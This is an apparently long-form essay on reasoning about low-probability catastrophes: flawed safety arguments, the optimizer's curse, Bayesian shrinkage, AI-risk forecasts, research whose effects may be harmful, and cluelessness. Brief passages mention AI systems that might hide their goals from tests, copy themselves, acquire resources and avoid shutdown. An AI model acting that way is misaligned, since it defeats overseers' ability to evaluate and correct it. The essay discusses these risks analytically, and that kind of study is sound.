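Suppose scientists calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

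The scientists have estimated only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. This gives

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3,

which is just over one in a million, or a thousand times the scientists' figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would change nothing. The result does depend on P(X | not A) as well as on the chance of a flaw. With a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the second term is larger than the first only if P(X | not A) is more than about one in a million.

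A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but a statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite gives a rate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. Most were rounding or copying mistakes, which need not overturn a conclusion. These figures don't establish a rate for fatal flaws, but they show that a rate of one in a billion is not credible.

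Ord and colleagues suggest estimating P(A) in three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had a sound theory, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. If each part has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, given that the parts before it are, the whole argument has about a 0.3 percent chance of failing.

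### The safety of particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group, Dar and colleagues, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that ten years of experiments had less than a 2 × 10^−8 chance of destroying the Earth, which they called a safe limit.

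In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the limit on the collider's risk by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. British guidelines for nuclear waste accept at most about a one in a million chance per year of killing roughly five people. Applying that standard consistently to everyone on Earth would require a risk well below 10^−15 per year.

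The other group, Busza and colleagues, had described Dar's limit as 100 million times lower than necessary for safety. Kent pointed out that a limit 100 million times higher would have allowed for the Earth's probable destruction within five years. Busza and colleagues then removed their reassuring descriptions, but as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised paper.

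Kent stresses that 2 × 10^−8 is an upper limit, not an estimate. The survival of the stars is consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which is what current physics implies. The figure of 120 deaths is therefore also an upper limit. He argues that this evidence could not justify the experiment by itself, but leaves open whether the theoretical arguments could.

Ord and colleagues also point out that the limit itself may be wrong. Its derivation takes about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there is a 0.3 percent chance of at least one, which is far larger than the limit. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. It had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it is, since nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Their corrected calculation still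 put the risk below 10^−12 per year. The argument was unsound but its conclusion still held, which shows why P(X | not A) can be much less than 1.

Later physicists built a stronger safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, which critics feared might produce a black hole. Theory implies that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, theory implies that it would keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Separate arguments are valuable because all of them must fail before the danger is real. If three independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

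Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied with the safety case for the LHC. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster if the safety case is flawed, P(X | not A), must then be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without an argument. But their conclusion depends on their reluctance to assign a lower probability. A physicist who puts P(X | not A) at one in a million, because the feared mechanism requires several unlikely things to be true at once, gets 0.65 expected deaths. The LHC has since run for years without disaster, which is consistent with either view.

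### Errors that raise a probability

The collider case shows that an unreliable estimate can be a reason to take a danger more seriously, though people often treat it as a reason to ignore the danger. If someone claims that the probability of a disaster is extremely low, almost any other value is higher, so the chance that the claim is wrong raises the overall probability. The chance of error has the opposite effect when someone claims that a disaster is nearly certain.

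With b = 100 and c = 1 as before, the break-even probability is about 1 percent. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the probability of H is 0.01 percent, but admits a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, she would put H at 10 percent. Her overall credence is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 10, or about 2 percent, which is above break-even, so she should work on H. A pessimist who has an argument for 95 percent, with the same chance of a flaw and the same 10 percent fallback, should lower his credence to 78 percent.

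This reasoning doesn't make every harmless act look dangerous. Dropping a pencil could destroy the world in some way nobody understands, but Ord and colleagues argue that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. A danger deserves attention when a plausible mechanism makes one choice riskier than the other. For the same reason, a flaw in a research plan does not automatically raise the chance that the plan will help, because the plan might also do harm. In such cases a person may be unable to settle on a single credence.

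Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong and the reported probability of one in a billion should stand, the overall probability is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### The optimizer's curse

When someone chooses the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). An estimate can be high because the option is good or because of an error in its favor, and choosing the highest estimate tends to select for both.

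The proof is short. Let μ be the true value of an option and V its estimate, and suppose that each estimate is unbiased, so that its average over many attempts would be μ. A person chooses option i because it has the highest estimate, while the best option is really k. Her choice means that V_i is at least as high as V_k. On average V_k equals μ_k, and μ_k is at least as high as μ_i. Therefore

E[V_i] ≥ E[V_k] = μ_k ≥ E[μ_i],

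and on average the chosen option is worth no more than its estimate, and usually less.

Suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about twice the standard deviation, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The top estimate is therefore more exaggerated, on average, when the list of possible projects is longer.

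The problem shrinks when the options differ in true value. The table shows the result for three options when the errors still have a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, after a reader noticed a mistake in their simulation. The original paper gave the disappointment for a gap of 1 as 0.22, less than half the true value.

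### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which here means a probability distribution for how good such options usually are. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the best revised estimate is a weighted average:

revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean,

α = (prior SD)² / [(prior SD)² + (error SD)²],

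where SD stands for standard deviation. An estimate with a small error keeps most of its weight, while one with a large error moves most of the way back to the prior mean.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. One project has an estimate of 10 with an error of 1, so α is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and the revised estimate is 8. Another has an estimate of 40 with an error of 20, so α is 4/(4 + 400), or about 0.01, and the revised estimate is about 0.4, one-twentieth of the first project's.

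The correction changes the ranking only because the errors differ. If all the projects had the same error and the same prior, every estimate would shrink by the same proportion and the highest would still come first. In the forum discussion *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, one contributor worries that the errors often do differ when people compare causes, since estimates of the value of AI safety research are far less certain than estimates of the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash.

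In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated such a comparison. Of 30 imaginary charities, 15 were "grounded", with an error of 50 lives, and 15 were "speculative", with an error of 200. The true effects of both kinds came from the same distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, but it usually wasn't the best charity. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and gave to the best-looking grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives as a donor who followed the highest estimate. A donor who applied the formula, multiplying grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, did even better. She still chose a speculative charity about 10 percent of the time.

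That result assumes that the true values of speculative charities vary no more than those of grounded ones. Because α depends on the ratio of the spread of errors to the spread of true values, projects with four times the spread in both need no extra discount. Research on rare disasters may well vary more in value than ordinary charity, since some of it is useless and some might prevent an enormous loss. Nobody can observe the true spread, and errors can be correlated, which makes the curse smaller. A person who invents numbers for the correction may therefore add new errors while trying to remove old ones.

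### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

The best-known application of this idea to charity is *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell and written by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He criticizes people who multiply several rough guesses and then act on the product because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. He says such people have no reason to prefer a well-supported estimate to a wild one.

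He compares two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. A beer-rating website he cites gets the same result by adding ten imaginary reviews with the average score of 3.66 to every beer. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky then considers a claim so rough that its error is as large as the claim itself. He measures value in units of the prior's standard deviation and sets the prior mean at zero. If someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error of X, then α is 1/(1 + X²) and the revised estimate is

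X/(X² + 1).

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Above 1, larger claims are worth less. Karnofsky therefore rejects the common defence that an argument with a 99.99 percent chance of being wrong still has a large expected value if the stakes are high enough. That defence applies an arbitrary, fixed discount, when the discount must grow with the size of the claim.

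He trusts conclusions more when several unrelated lines of evidence support them. In the example above, 25 independent estimates averaging 40 would have a combined error of 20/√25, or 4. The revised estimate would then be 8, the same as for the project with the more precise evidence.

Karnofsky doesn't reject expected value as a goal. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, explains in a comment that explicit calculations can mislead because they leave out too much, and that rough common sense may approximate the true expected value better. Ord agrees in the comments that people should shrink their estimates, but argues that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is right for the most extreme cases.

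### Why the shape of the prior matters

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* develops a similar reply. A normal distribution has thin tails, so it gives almost no probability to values far from the mean. In Karnofsky's model, a true value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10^22 times less likely than a value at the mean. Someone who starts from that prior has nearly ruled out very effective projects before seeing any evidence, which is why the evidence can't persuade her.

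The two-project example has the same weakness. Under its prior, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 should turn up less than once in 200,000 tries. Someone who got such an estimate should suspect that their prior was too narrow.

The table compares the normal prior with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails. Half of its probability lies between −2 and 2.

| Estimate | Error | Revised estimate, normal prior | Revised estimate, Cauchy prior |
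|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 9.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.04 | 7.4 |

The heavy-tailed Cauchy prior still puts the well-supported project first and cuts the largest claim by a factor of more than 50, but it doesn't make a claim worth less for being larger. The project with the largest claim is worth three-quarters as much as the well-supported one, compared with a two-hundredth as much under the normal prior. A modest amount of further evidence could put it ahead under the Cauchy prior.

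The estimates for the three hypotheses can be adjusted in a similar way. Suppose the expected stakes of hypotheses like these follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve), with a median of 0.5 and a standard deviation corresponding to a factor of 3. Suppose also that the estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5 for A, 3 for B and 10 for C.

| Hypothesis | Original estimate | Revised median | Revised expected value |
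|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| B | 1 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| C | 2 | 0.65 | 1.06 |

C now has the lowest median but still the highest expected value, because the adjustment leaves some chance that its expected stake is very large. Its lead over B has fallen from a factor of 2 to about 1.1. That lead is small enough that tractability and the number of people already working on each hypothesis should decide where the next researcher goes.

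A person can also shrink an estimate too much. The formula assumes that the estimate contains no prior judgement, but a careful analyst may already have lowered her figure because it looked too good, and applying the prior would then count that judgement twice.

The best evidence against a very thin-tailed prior is that fairly solid calculations give some work on preventing extinction a high value. *Bayesian Adjustment* uses asteroids as an example. If an impact large enough to cause extinction has a one-in-a-million chance of happening per century, preventing it saves about 10,000 of the people now alive in expectation. Astronomers ruled out an imminent impact of that size for about $100 million, or roughly $10,000 per life. That was about ten times the cost of saving a life through international aid, so the asteroid work would be as cost-effective as aid if humanity's future mattered ten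 times as much as everyone now living. The example shows that good opportunities of this kind can exist, but not that a particular AI safety project is one of them, because safety researchers can't count the ways a future system might fail as astronomers could count asteroids.

### How far forecasts of AI catastrophe differ

Nobody has derived the probability of an AI catastrophe from an established theory, so the available numbers are people's credences. In the 2023 survey that Jones cites, the median answer was 5 percent when researchers were asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10 percent when they were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, but with samples this large, chance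 alone should not have produced such a big difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding design in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Over several months they made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. In a later project, the institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to find out together why they disagreed.

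| Outcome by 2100 | Less worried group | More worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (tournament) | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (AI experts) |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years (tournament) | 2.1% (superforecasters) | 12% (AI experts) |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe (later project) | 0.12% (sceptics) | 20% (worried participants) |

The institute chose the participants in the last row because they disagreed, so that row exaggerates the general spread of opinion. Still, neither group moved much toward the other after weeks of discussion. All of these answers date from 2022 and 2023, before AI agents had attacked real companies, so the same people might answer differently now.

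A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Nobody can check this for extinction, which can happen only once and would leave no one to do the checking. The institute instead compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. This is slight evidence that the experts are better at predicting the speed of AI progress. But people who did better on the short-term questions did not give systematically different answers about extinction, so short-term accuracy doesn't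 tell us whose long-term forecast to trust.

The participants in the later project also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about 1 point. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after such systems existed, and no test in the next few years is likely to settle that.

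A person deciding what to work on may not need to settle the disagreement either. If her break-even probability is 0.1 percent, both groups' forecasts are above it. If it is 1 percent, she has to decide how much weight to give each group. Giving 4.4 percent of the weight to the worried group's forecast of 20 percent and the rest to the sceptics' 0.12 percent brings her overall credence to 1 percent, so she would need to be more than 95 percent confident in the sceptics to conclude that the danger fell below her threshold.

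## Research that may do harm, and effects whose sign is unknown

In the example with hypotheses A, B and C, misdirected research wastes a year but never makes anything worse. Pascal's matrix is similarly incomplete, because it contains only one god. The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied that an imam "could reason just as well this way". If a rival god punishes the people Pascal's god rewards, the same reasoning seems to support opposite choices.

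### The many-gods objection

In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan turns Diderot's remark into a matrix with one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. If salvation is infinitely good, Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected value, while non-belief has finite expected value. The wager then no longer singles out Christianity, but it still favors adopting some religion. To avoid that conclusion, the non-believer must add a possible god who saves non-believers and annihilates everyone else.

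Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, describe a rival possibility that involves no god. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober suggested that undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. If every option could lead to infinite reward or infinite punishment, every expected value becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an even more awkward case, a god who punishes the people who wager for him.

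Duncan doesn't think that these bare possibilities defeat the wager. He imagines drawing a ball from an urn that holds one white ball and 999,999 black ones. One lottery ticket wins if the ball is black, and another wins if it is white. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, but anyone should obviously choose the first. So probabilities must still matter when the prize is enormous.

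His solution is to replace infinity with a finite number H, as large as anyone likes. Christianity then has a higher expected value than non-belief when

p_c − p_s > f/H.

Here p_c is the credence in a god who saves only Christians, p_s is the credence in one who saves only non-believers, and f is a finite term for everything else in the matrix. As H grows, f/H approaches zero and the choice depends on which god is more probable, so the wager can't replace evidence about religion. *Surreal Decisions* (2021), by Eddy Chen and Daniel Rubio, also concludes that the right bet depends on a person's credences, though it keeps the infinite prize and uses a number system that can compare infinities.

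Duncan thinks the evidence doesn't favour the Christian god over the one who saves non-believers. He grants that only the Christian god has scriptures, but he distrusts their testimony because the Gospels are inconsistent in places and were written decades after the events by people who were not eyewitnesses. This is a demanding position to defend because, when H is arbitrarily large, even slight evidence for one god decides the matter unless something fully offsets it.

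### Equal stakes on both sides

Suppose a research project has a probability q of preventing a catastrophe and a probability r of causing one, with the same stake V in both cases. Its expected value, before subtracting the cost of the work, is

qV − rV = (q − r)V.

| q | r | V = 1,000 | V = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 20 | 20,000 |
| 2% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 3% | −10 | −10,000 |

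A larger stake magnifies a project's expected benefit or harm but doesn't change which of the two it is. If the work costs c, it is worth doing when q − r exceeds c/V, which is the same condition as Duncan's. With a cost of 1 and a stake of a million, q needs to exceed r by just over one in a million. But if q is 2 percent and the researcher knows only that r is between 1 and 3 percent, the expected value could be anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000.

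The probabilities of harm and benefit cancel when someone has no more reason to expect one than the other. Dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, for example, but it might just as easily save it. A known mechanism for either outcome breaks this symmetry. If a laboratory experiment could release a virus, imagining that the experiment might somehow destroy an unknown virus doesn't offset that danger.

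Safety research has plausible ways to help and to do harm, so she can't assume that r is zero, as the original matrix does, or that it equals q.

### How safety research could raise the risk

#### Advancing capabilities

Research that makes AI systems do what people want also makes them better products. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s, and researchers have used it to align language models. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but the method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build more powerful systems.

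Nielsen's further objection applies even if researchers learn to control AI completely. He thinks the main danger is the power AI gives its users, such as the ability to design a deadly virus. Armies and criminals can adapt the methods companies use to make a model safe. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of additional training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. On this view, alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities without preventing their misuse. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

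The size of this effect matters, and nobody has measured it well. Suppose the rest of the field lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points for each year it has before powerful AI arrives. A project that lowers the risk by a further 0.1 points then does more good than harm only if it brings the arrival forward by less than about ten weeks. This limit is the same however bad the catastrophe would be. If companies would have developed the same method themselves a month later, the project's benefit and its harm both shrink.

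#### Making deployment acceptable sooner

Safety research can increase risk if it leads a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back as too dangerous. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if released, and safety research lowers this to 5 percent. If the company would have released the system anyway, the research removes 15 percentage points of risk. If the company would have held the system back at 20 percent but releases it at 5 percent, the research adds 5 points.

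Let d be the probability that the company would have released the system without the research. The research lowers the total risk if

0.05 < 0.20 × d,

that is, if d is above 25 percent. This calculation assumes that holding the system back is safe, so it is too hard on the research if a rival would release something worse. It also ignores the benefits of the system. But a company that would bear only a small part of the damage may accept a level of risk that the public would not.

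The effect is worst under hypothesis C, where the fatal faults appear only when correction is no longer possible. Research that removes everyday faults would then make the system profitable and leave the fatal ones in place. If failures get worse gradually, the same research is more likely to help, because fixing small faults is progress toward fixing large ones.

#### False reassurance

A test can't lower the expected value of a decision for someone who understands its accuracy, because she can always ignore the result. It can do harm when people trust it too much. In the earlier example of an AI system that may hide its goals, if 80 percent of dangerous systems pass the test, a pass should lower the estimated chance that the system is dangerous only from 5 percent to 4 percent. Suppose a regulator wrongly believes that only 5 percent of dangerous systems pass. After a pass, she calculates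 a 0.26 percent chance that the system is dangerous, which is below her limit of 1 percent, and approves it. She would have refused without the test, so the test has created a 4 percent chance that she approves a dangerous system.

#### The case for doing the work anyway

The obvious reply to Nielsen is that uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse than controlled superintelligence. He accepts that alignment reduces the danger of losing control, at least in the short term, but compares it to arm strength in a swimmer, which helps up to a point but won't get her to the Olympics if she trains nothing else. He also finds some hope in history. People in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, but laws and institutions improved. He thinks it would be foolish to rely on them improving fast enough this time.

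Nielsen's argument works best against research that makes AI easier to sell, and is much weaker against research on defences against engineered viruses or on whether a model conceals its goals. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, and he thinks building capacity elsewhere is nearly always better at the margin. Applying this test can lower r but doesn't guarantee a high q, because a project outside the companies can be harmless but useless.

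Someone who is unsure whether research will help or do harm might start it and plan to stop if it turns out to be harmful. This works only if stopping is easy. Once people earn their living from a programme, and outsiders depend on them to judge its value, it may continue long after evidence suggests it is harmful. Publishing a result is even harder to reverse, and when several groups can each decide independently to publish, at least one is likely to do so (the unilateralist's curse).

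### Clancy's model of faster science

In the (q − r)V formula, the stakes of benefit and harm are equal. Often they aren't, and the larger stake can then change the sign of the expected value. For example, in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether a funder should speed up science in general if biology will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He calls the period that follows the "time of perils", a term he uses only for biological dangers.

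The ordinary benefits are large. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

#### The break-even death rate

Clancy first imagines a parent who can delay the time of perils by a year, at the price of losing a year of science. Let U be the value of a lifetime and d the extra annual chance of death during the time of perils. One more dangerous year costs the child and grandchild 2dU in expectation, because if the child dies the grandchild will never be born. The year of science raises the value of the grandchild's life by about 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through longer life. Science is therefore worthwhile when

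2d < 0.125% + 0.261%,

which means that d must be below about 0.2 percent a year.

His fuller models lower the break-even rate to between 0.13 and 0.15 percent. He derives estimates for d of about 0.002 percent from superforecasters and 0.04 percent from biosecurity experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If extra deaths were the only harm, both groups' forecasts would support faster science.

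#### Adding extinction

The result is less clear if an engineered virus could end civilization. Clancy measures the value of the future after the time of perils in units of one year of welfare for everyone now alive. The last column of the table gives the value above which faster science does more harm than good. The ranges reflect two ways of modelling health.

| Forecasters | Annual extinction risk | Break-even value of the future |
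|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | about 19,000–91,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 1 in 4,375 | about 95–470 years |

With the more realistic health model, his figures imply that the ordinary benefits of a year of science are worth about 8 to 11 days of present welfare. Dividing those days by the extinction risk gives the lower end of each range. Someone who expects income to grow by 1 percent a year and discounts the future at 1.4 percent a year would value it at 95 years of present welfare. She would need a discount rate of 0.05 percent to value it at 19,000 years.

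Faster science might also make the dangerous period safer. Clancy assumes a 2 percent chance each year that a major change, such as transformative AI, ends the period when past trends are a guide. The period therefore lasts about 50 years on average, and starting it a year early adds about 2 percent to people's exposure. To offset this, the extra science would have to lower the annual extinction risk by about 2 percent. A typical year of science lowers ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 percent.

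#### Clancy's own judgment

Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being closer to the truth than the experts. In the tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' answers tended to give lower risks. People who worried more about AI also gave higher probabilities to natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. Finally, in an earlier study, specialists' forecasts added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks in 2013–2022, and apparently only one occurred. This last point is weak evidence, because even if the midpoint of their forecasts, 2.75 attacks, had been correct, there would have been about a one in four chance of seeing at most one.

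If the experts are right, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries don't depend on further basic science, in which case slowing it wouldn't help. If they do depend on it, he sees an even chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils by producing defences. That leaves a probability of

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. Clancy concludes that funders should generally pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals. He is reluctant to calculate an overall expected value because he distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience.

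A rough calculation shows that a person could be 94 percent confident that faster science is good and still have reason to oppose it. A 6.25 percent chance that faster science adds a 1 in 4,375 risk is equivalent to an added risk of 1 in 70,000. If its ordinary benefits are worth 11 days of present welfare, faster science is harmful in expectation when the future is worth more than about 2,100 years of present welfare.

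However, this leaves out the equally likely case in which faster science produces defences. If faster science lowers the risk in that case by as much as it raises the risk in the bad case, the two effects cancel and only the ordinary benefits matter. If it lowers the risk by half as much, the break-even value rises to about 4,200 years. The answer depends on the difference between two effects that are both very hard to estimate.

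### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves distinguishes two forms of it in *Cluelessness*. In the simple form, an action has huge unpredictable effects, but nobody has a reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. Driving home by a different road could delay another driver, change which child she later conceives, and so alter history. That child could become a tyrant or prevent one from being born. Against the philosopher James Lenman, Greaves argues that people can treat such possibilities as equally likely and ignore them.

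In a complex case, there are real reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects than another and reasons to expect the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Research that makes AI both more controllable and more profitable is an example. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that even the simple cases are more troubling than she thinks.

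Most people's uncertainty about a complex case isn't like an exact tie, so setting q equal to r doesn't capture it. If the two were exactly equal, any small bonus would settle the matter. Suppose the research would also save one person's life for certain. Most people who can't tell whether the research makes extinction more likely wouldn't regard that one life as deciding the question, which is a reason to represent their uncertainty with more than one probability.

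### Credences as a set of probabilities

An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities that a person considers compatible with her evidence. Suppose her set for a project has two members, and the stake is 1,000. On the first, q is 3 percent and r is 1 percent, so the project is worth 20. On the second, q is 1 percent and r is 2 percent, so it is worth −10. She could also run a quarter of the project, do ordinary work worth 1 on both, or do nothing.

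| Option | q = 3%, r = 1% | q = 1%, r = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Full project | 20 | −10 |
| Quarter of the project | 5 | −2.5 |
| Ordinary work | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Expected-value reasoning gives no single answer here, and several rules compete to replace it:

- Maximality permits an option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set. It rules out only doing nothing, because ordinary work is better on both.
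- E-admissibility permits only options that are best on at least one probability, so it also rules out the quarter-size project.
- Maximin picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value, which is ordinary work.
- Minimax regret picks the option that can fall short of the best by the least. The full project falls short by at most 11 and ordinary work by up to 19, so it recommends the full project.
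- A weighted average turns the set back into a single probability. It favours the full project if the first member gets more than about 37 percent of the weight.

Raising the stake tenfold makes the full project worth 200 or −100, but the first four rules still give the same recommendations. The threshold above which the weighted average favours the full project falls only slightly, from about 37 percent to about 34. Better evidence about harm can make more difference. If a study showed that r was only 0.5 percent on both members, the project would be worth 25 or 5, and all five rules would recommend it.

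Maximality often doesn't settle a choice. If a person's set of probabilities is wide enough, it doesn't even rank buying malaria nets above paying for holidays. Maximin can also lead her to reject a sure improvement. Suppose she considers two projects, one after the other. The first is worth 15 on one probability and −10 on the other, and the second is worth −10 and 15. Under maximin she refuses each of them, but doing both is worth 5 whichever probability is right. She can avoid the mistake by judging complete plans, provided she knows which choices are coming.

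### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A set of probabilities still covers only the outcomes that a person has imagined. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that many important futures are missing from anyone's list. Researchers in 2015 who worried about alignment might not have thought of a chatbot that would draw enormous investment into AI. Someone who adds up only the outcomes she can name may get the sign of the expected value wrong even if her arithmetic is correct.

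DiGiovanni therefore proposes a version of expected value that allows for unawareness, and argues that nobody can use it to rank strategies by their total consequences. According to a summary of the argument, also titled *Cluelessness*, people should avoid precise numbers, and they shouldn't always force themselves to make a best guess either. The summary concludes that when their understanding is this coarse, they have no justification for preferring any action to any other based on its consequences.

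The natural reply is that people have to do something, and that a best guess is better than nothing. How good must the guess be? Suppose a project is worth either 20 or −20, and a is the probability that a researcher correctly guesses which. If she guesses that it is good, its expected value is

20a − 20(1 − a) = 20(2a − 1).

If her guess is right 51 percent of the time, the project has an expected value of 0.4, compared with 1 for the ordinary work. The project becomes the better choice above 52.5 percent. With ten times the stake, that threshold falls to 50.25 percent. Large stakes can therefore justify acting on a very weak guess, as long as it really is better than chance.

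DiGiovanni denies that people can assume this, because he thinks intuitions about the far future may be wrong for systematic reasons, so that errors don't average out. If *a* could be anywhere from 45 to 55 percent, the project is worth between −2 and 2, and the researcher again has a set of expected values, some positive and some negative. Past experience is little help in testing these intuitions. Years after ChatGPT appeared, informed people still disagree about whether the feedback method behind it raised or lowered existential risk, so it is hard to judge how accurate the guesses of the people who developed the method were.

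*A case for ignoring unawareness* defends a more practical reply. It argues that people can sometimes have reasons based on consequences to prefer one action even when its expected value isn't higher under every probability assignment, especially once they consider pragmatic factors. DiGiovanni objects that "ignore it" is an unclear instruction, since it could mean buying malaria nets or trying to include every speculative effect anyone can think of.

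The dispute is still open. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (*Announcing*) invited essays responding to DiGiovanni, offering $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a decisive critique.

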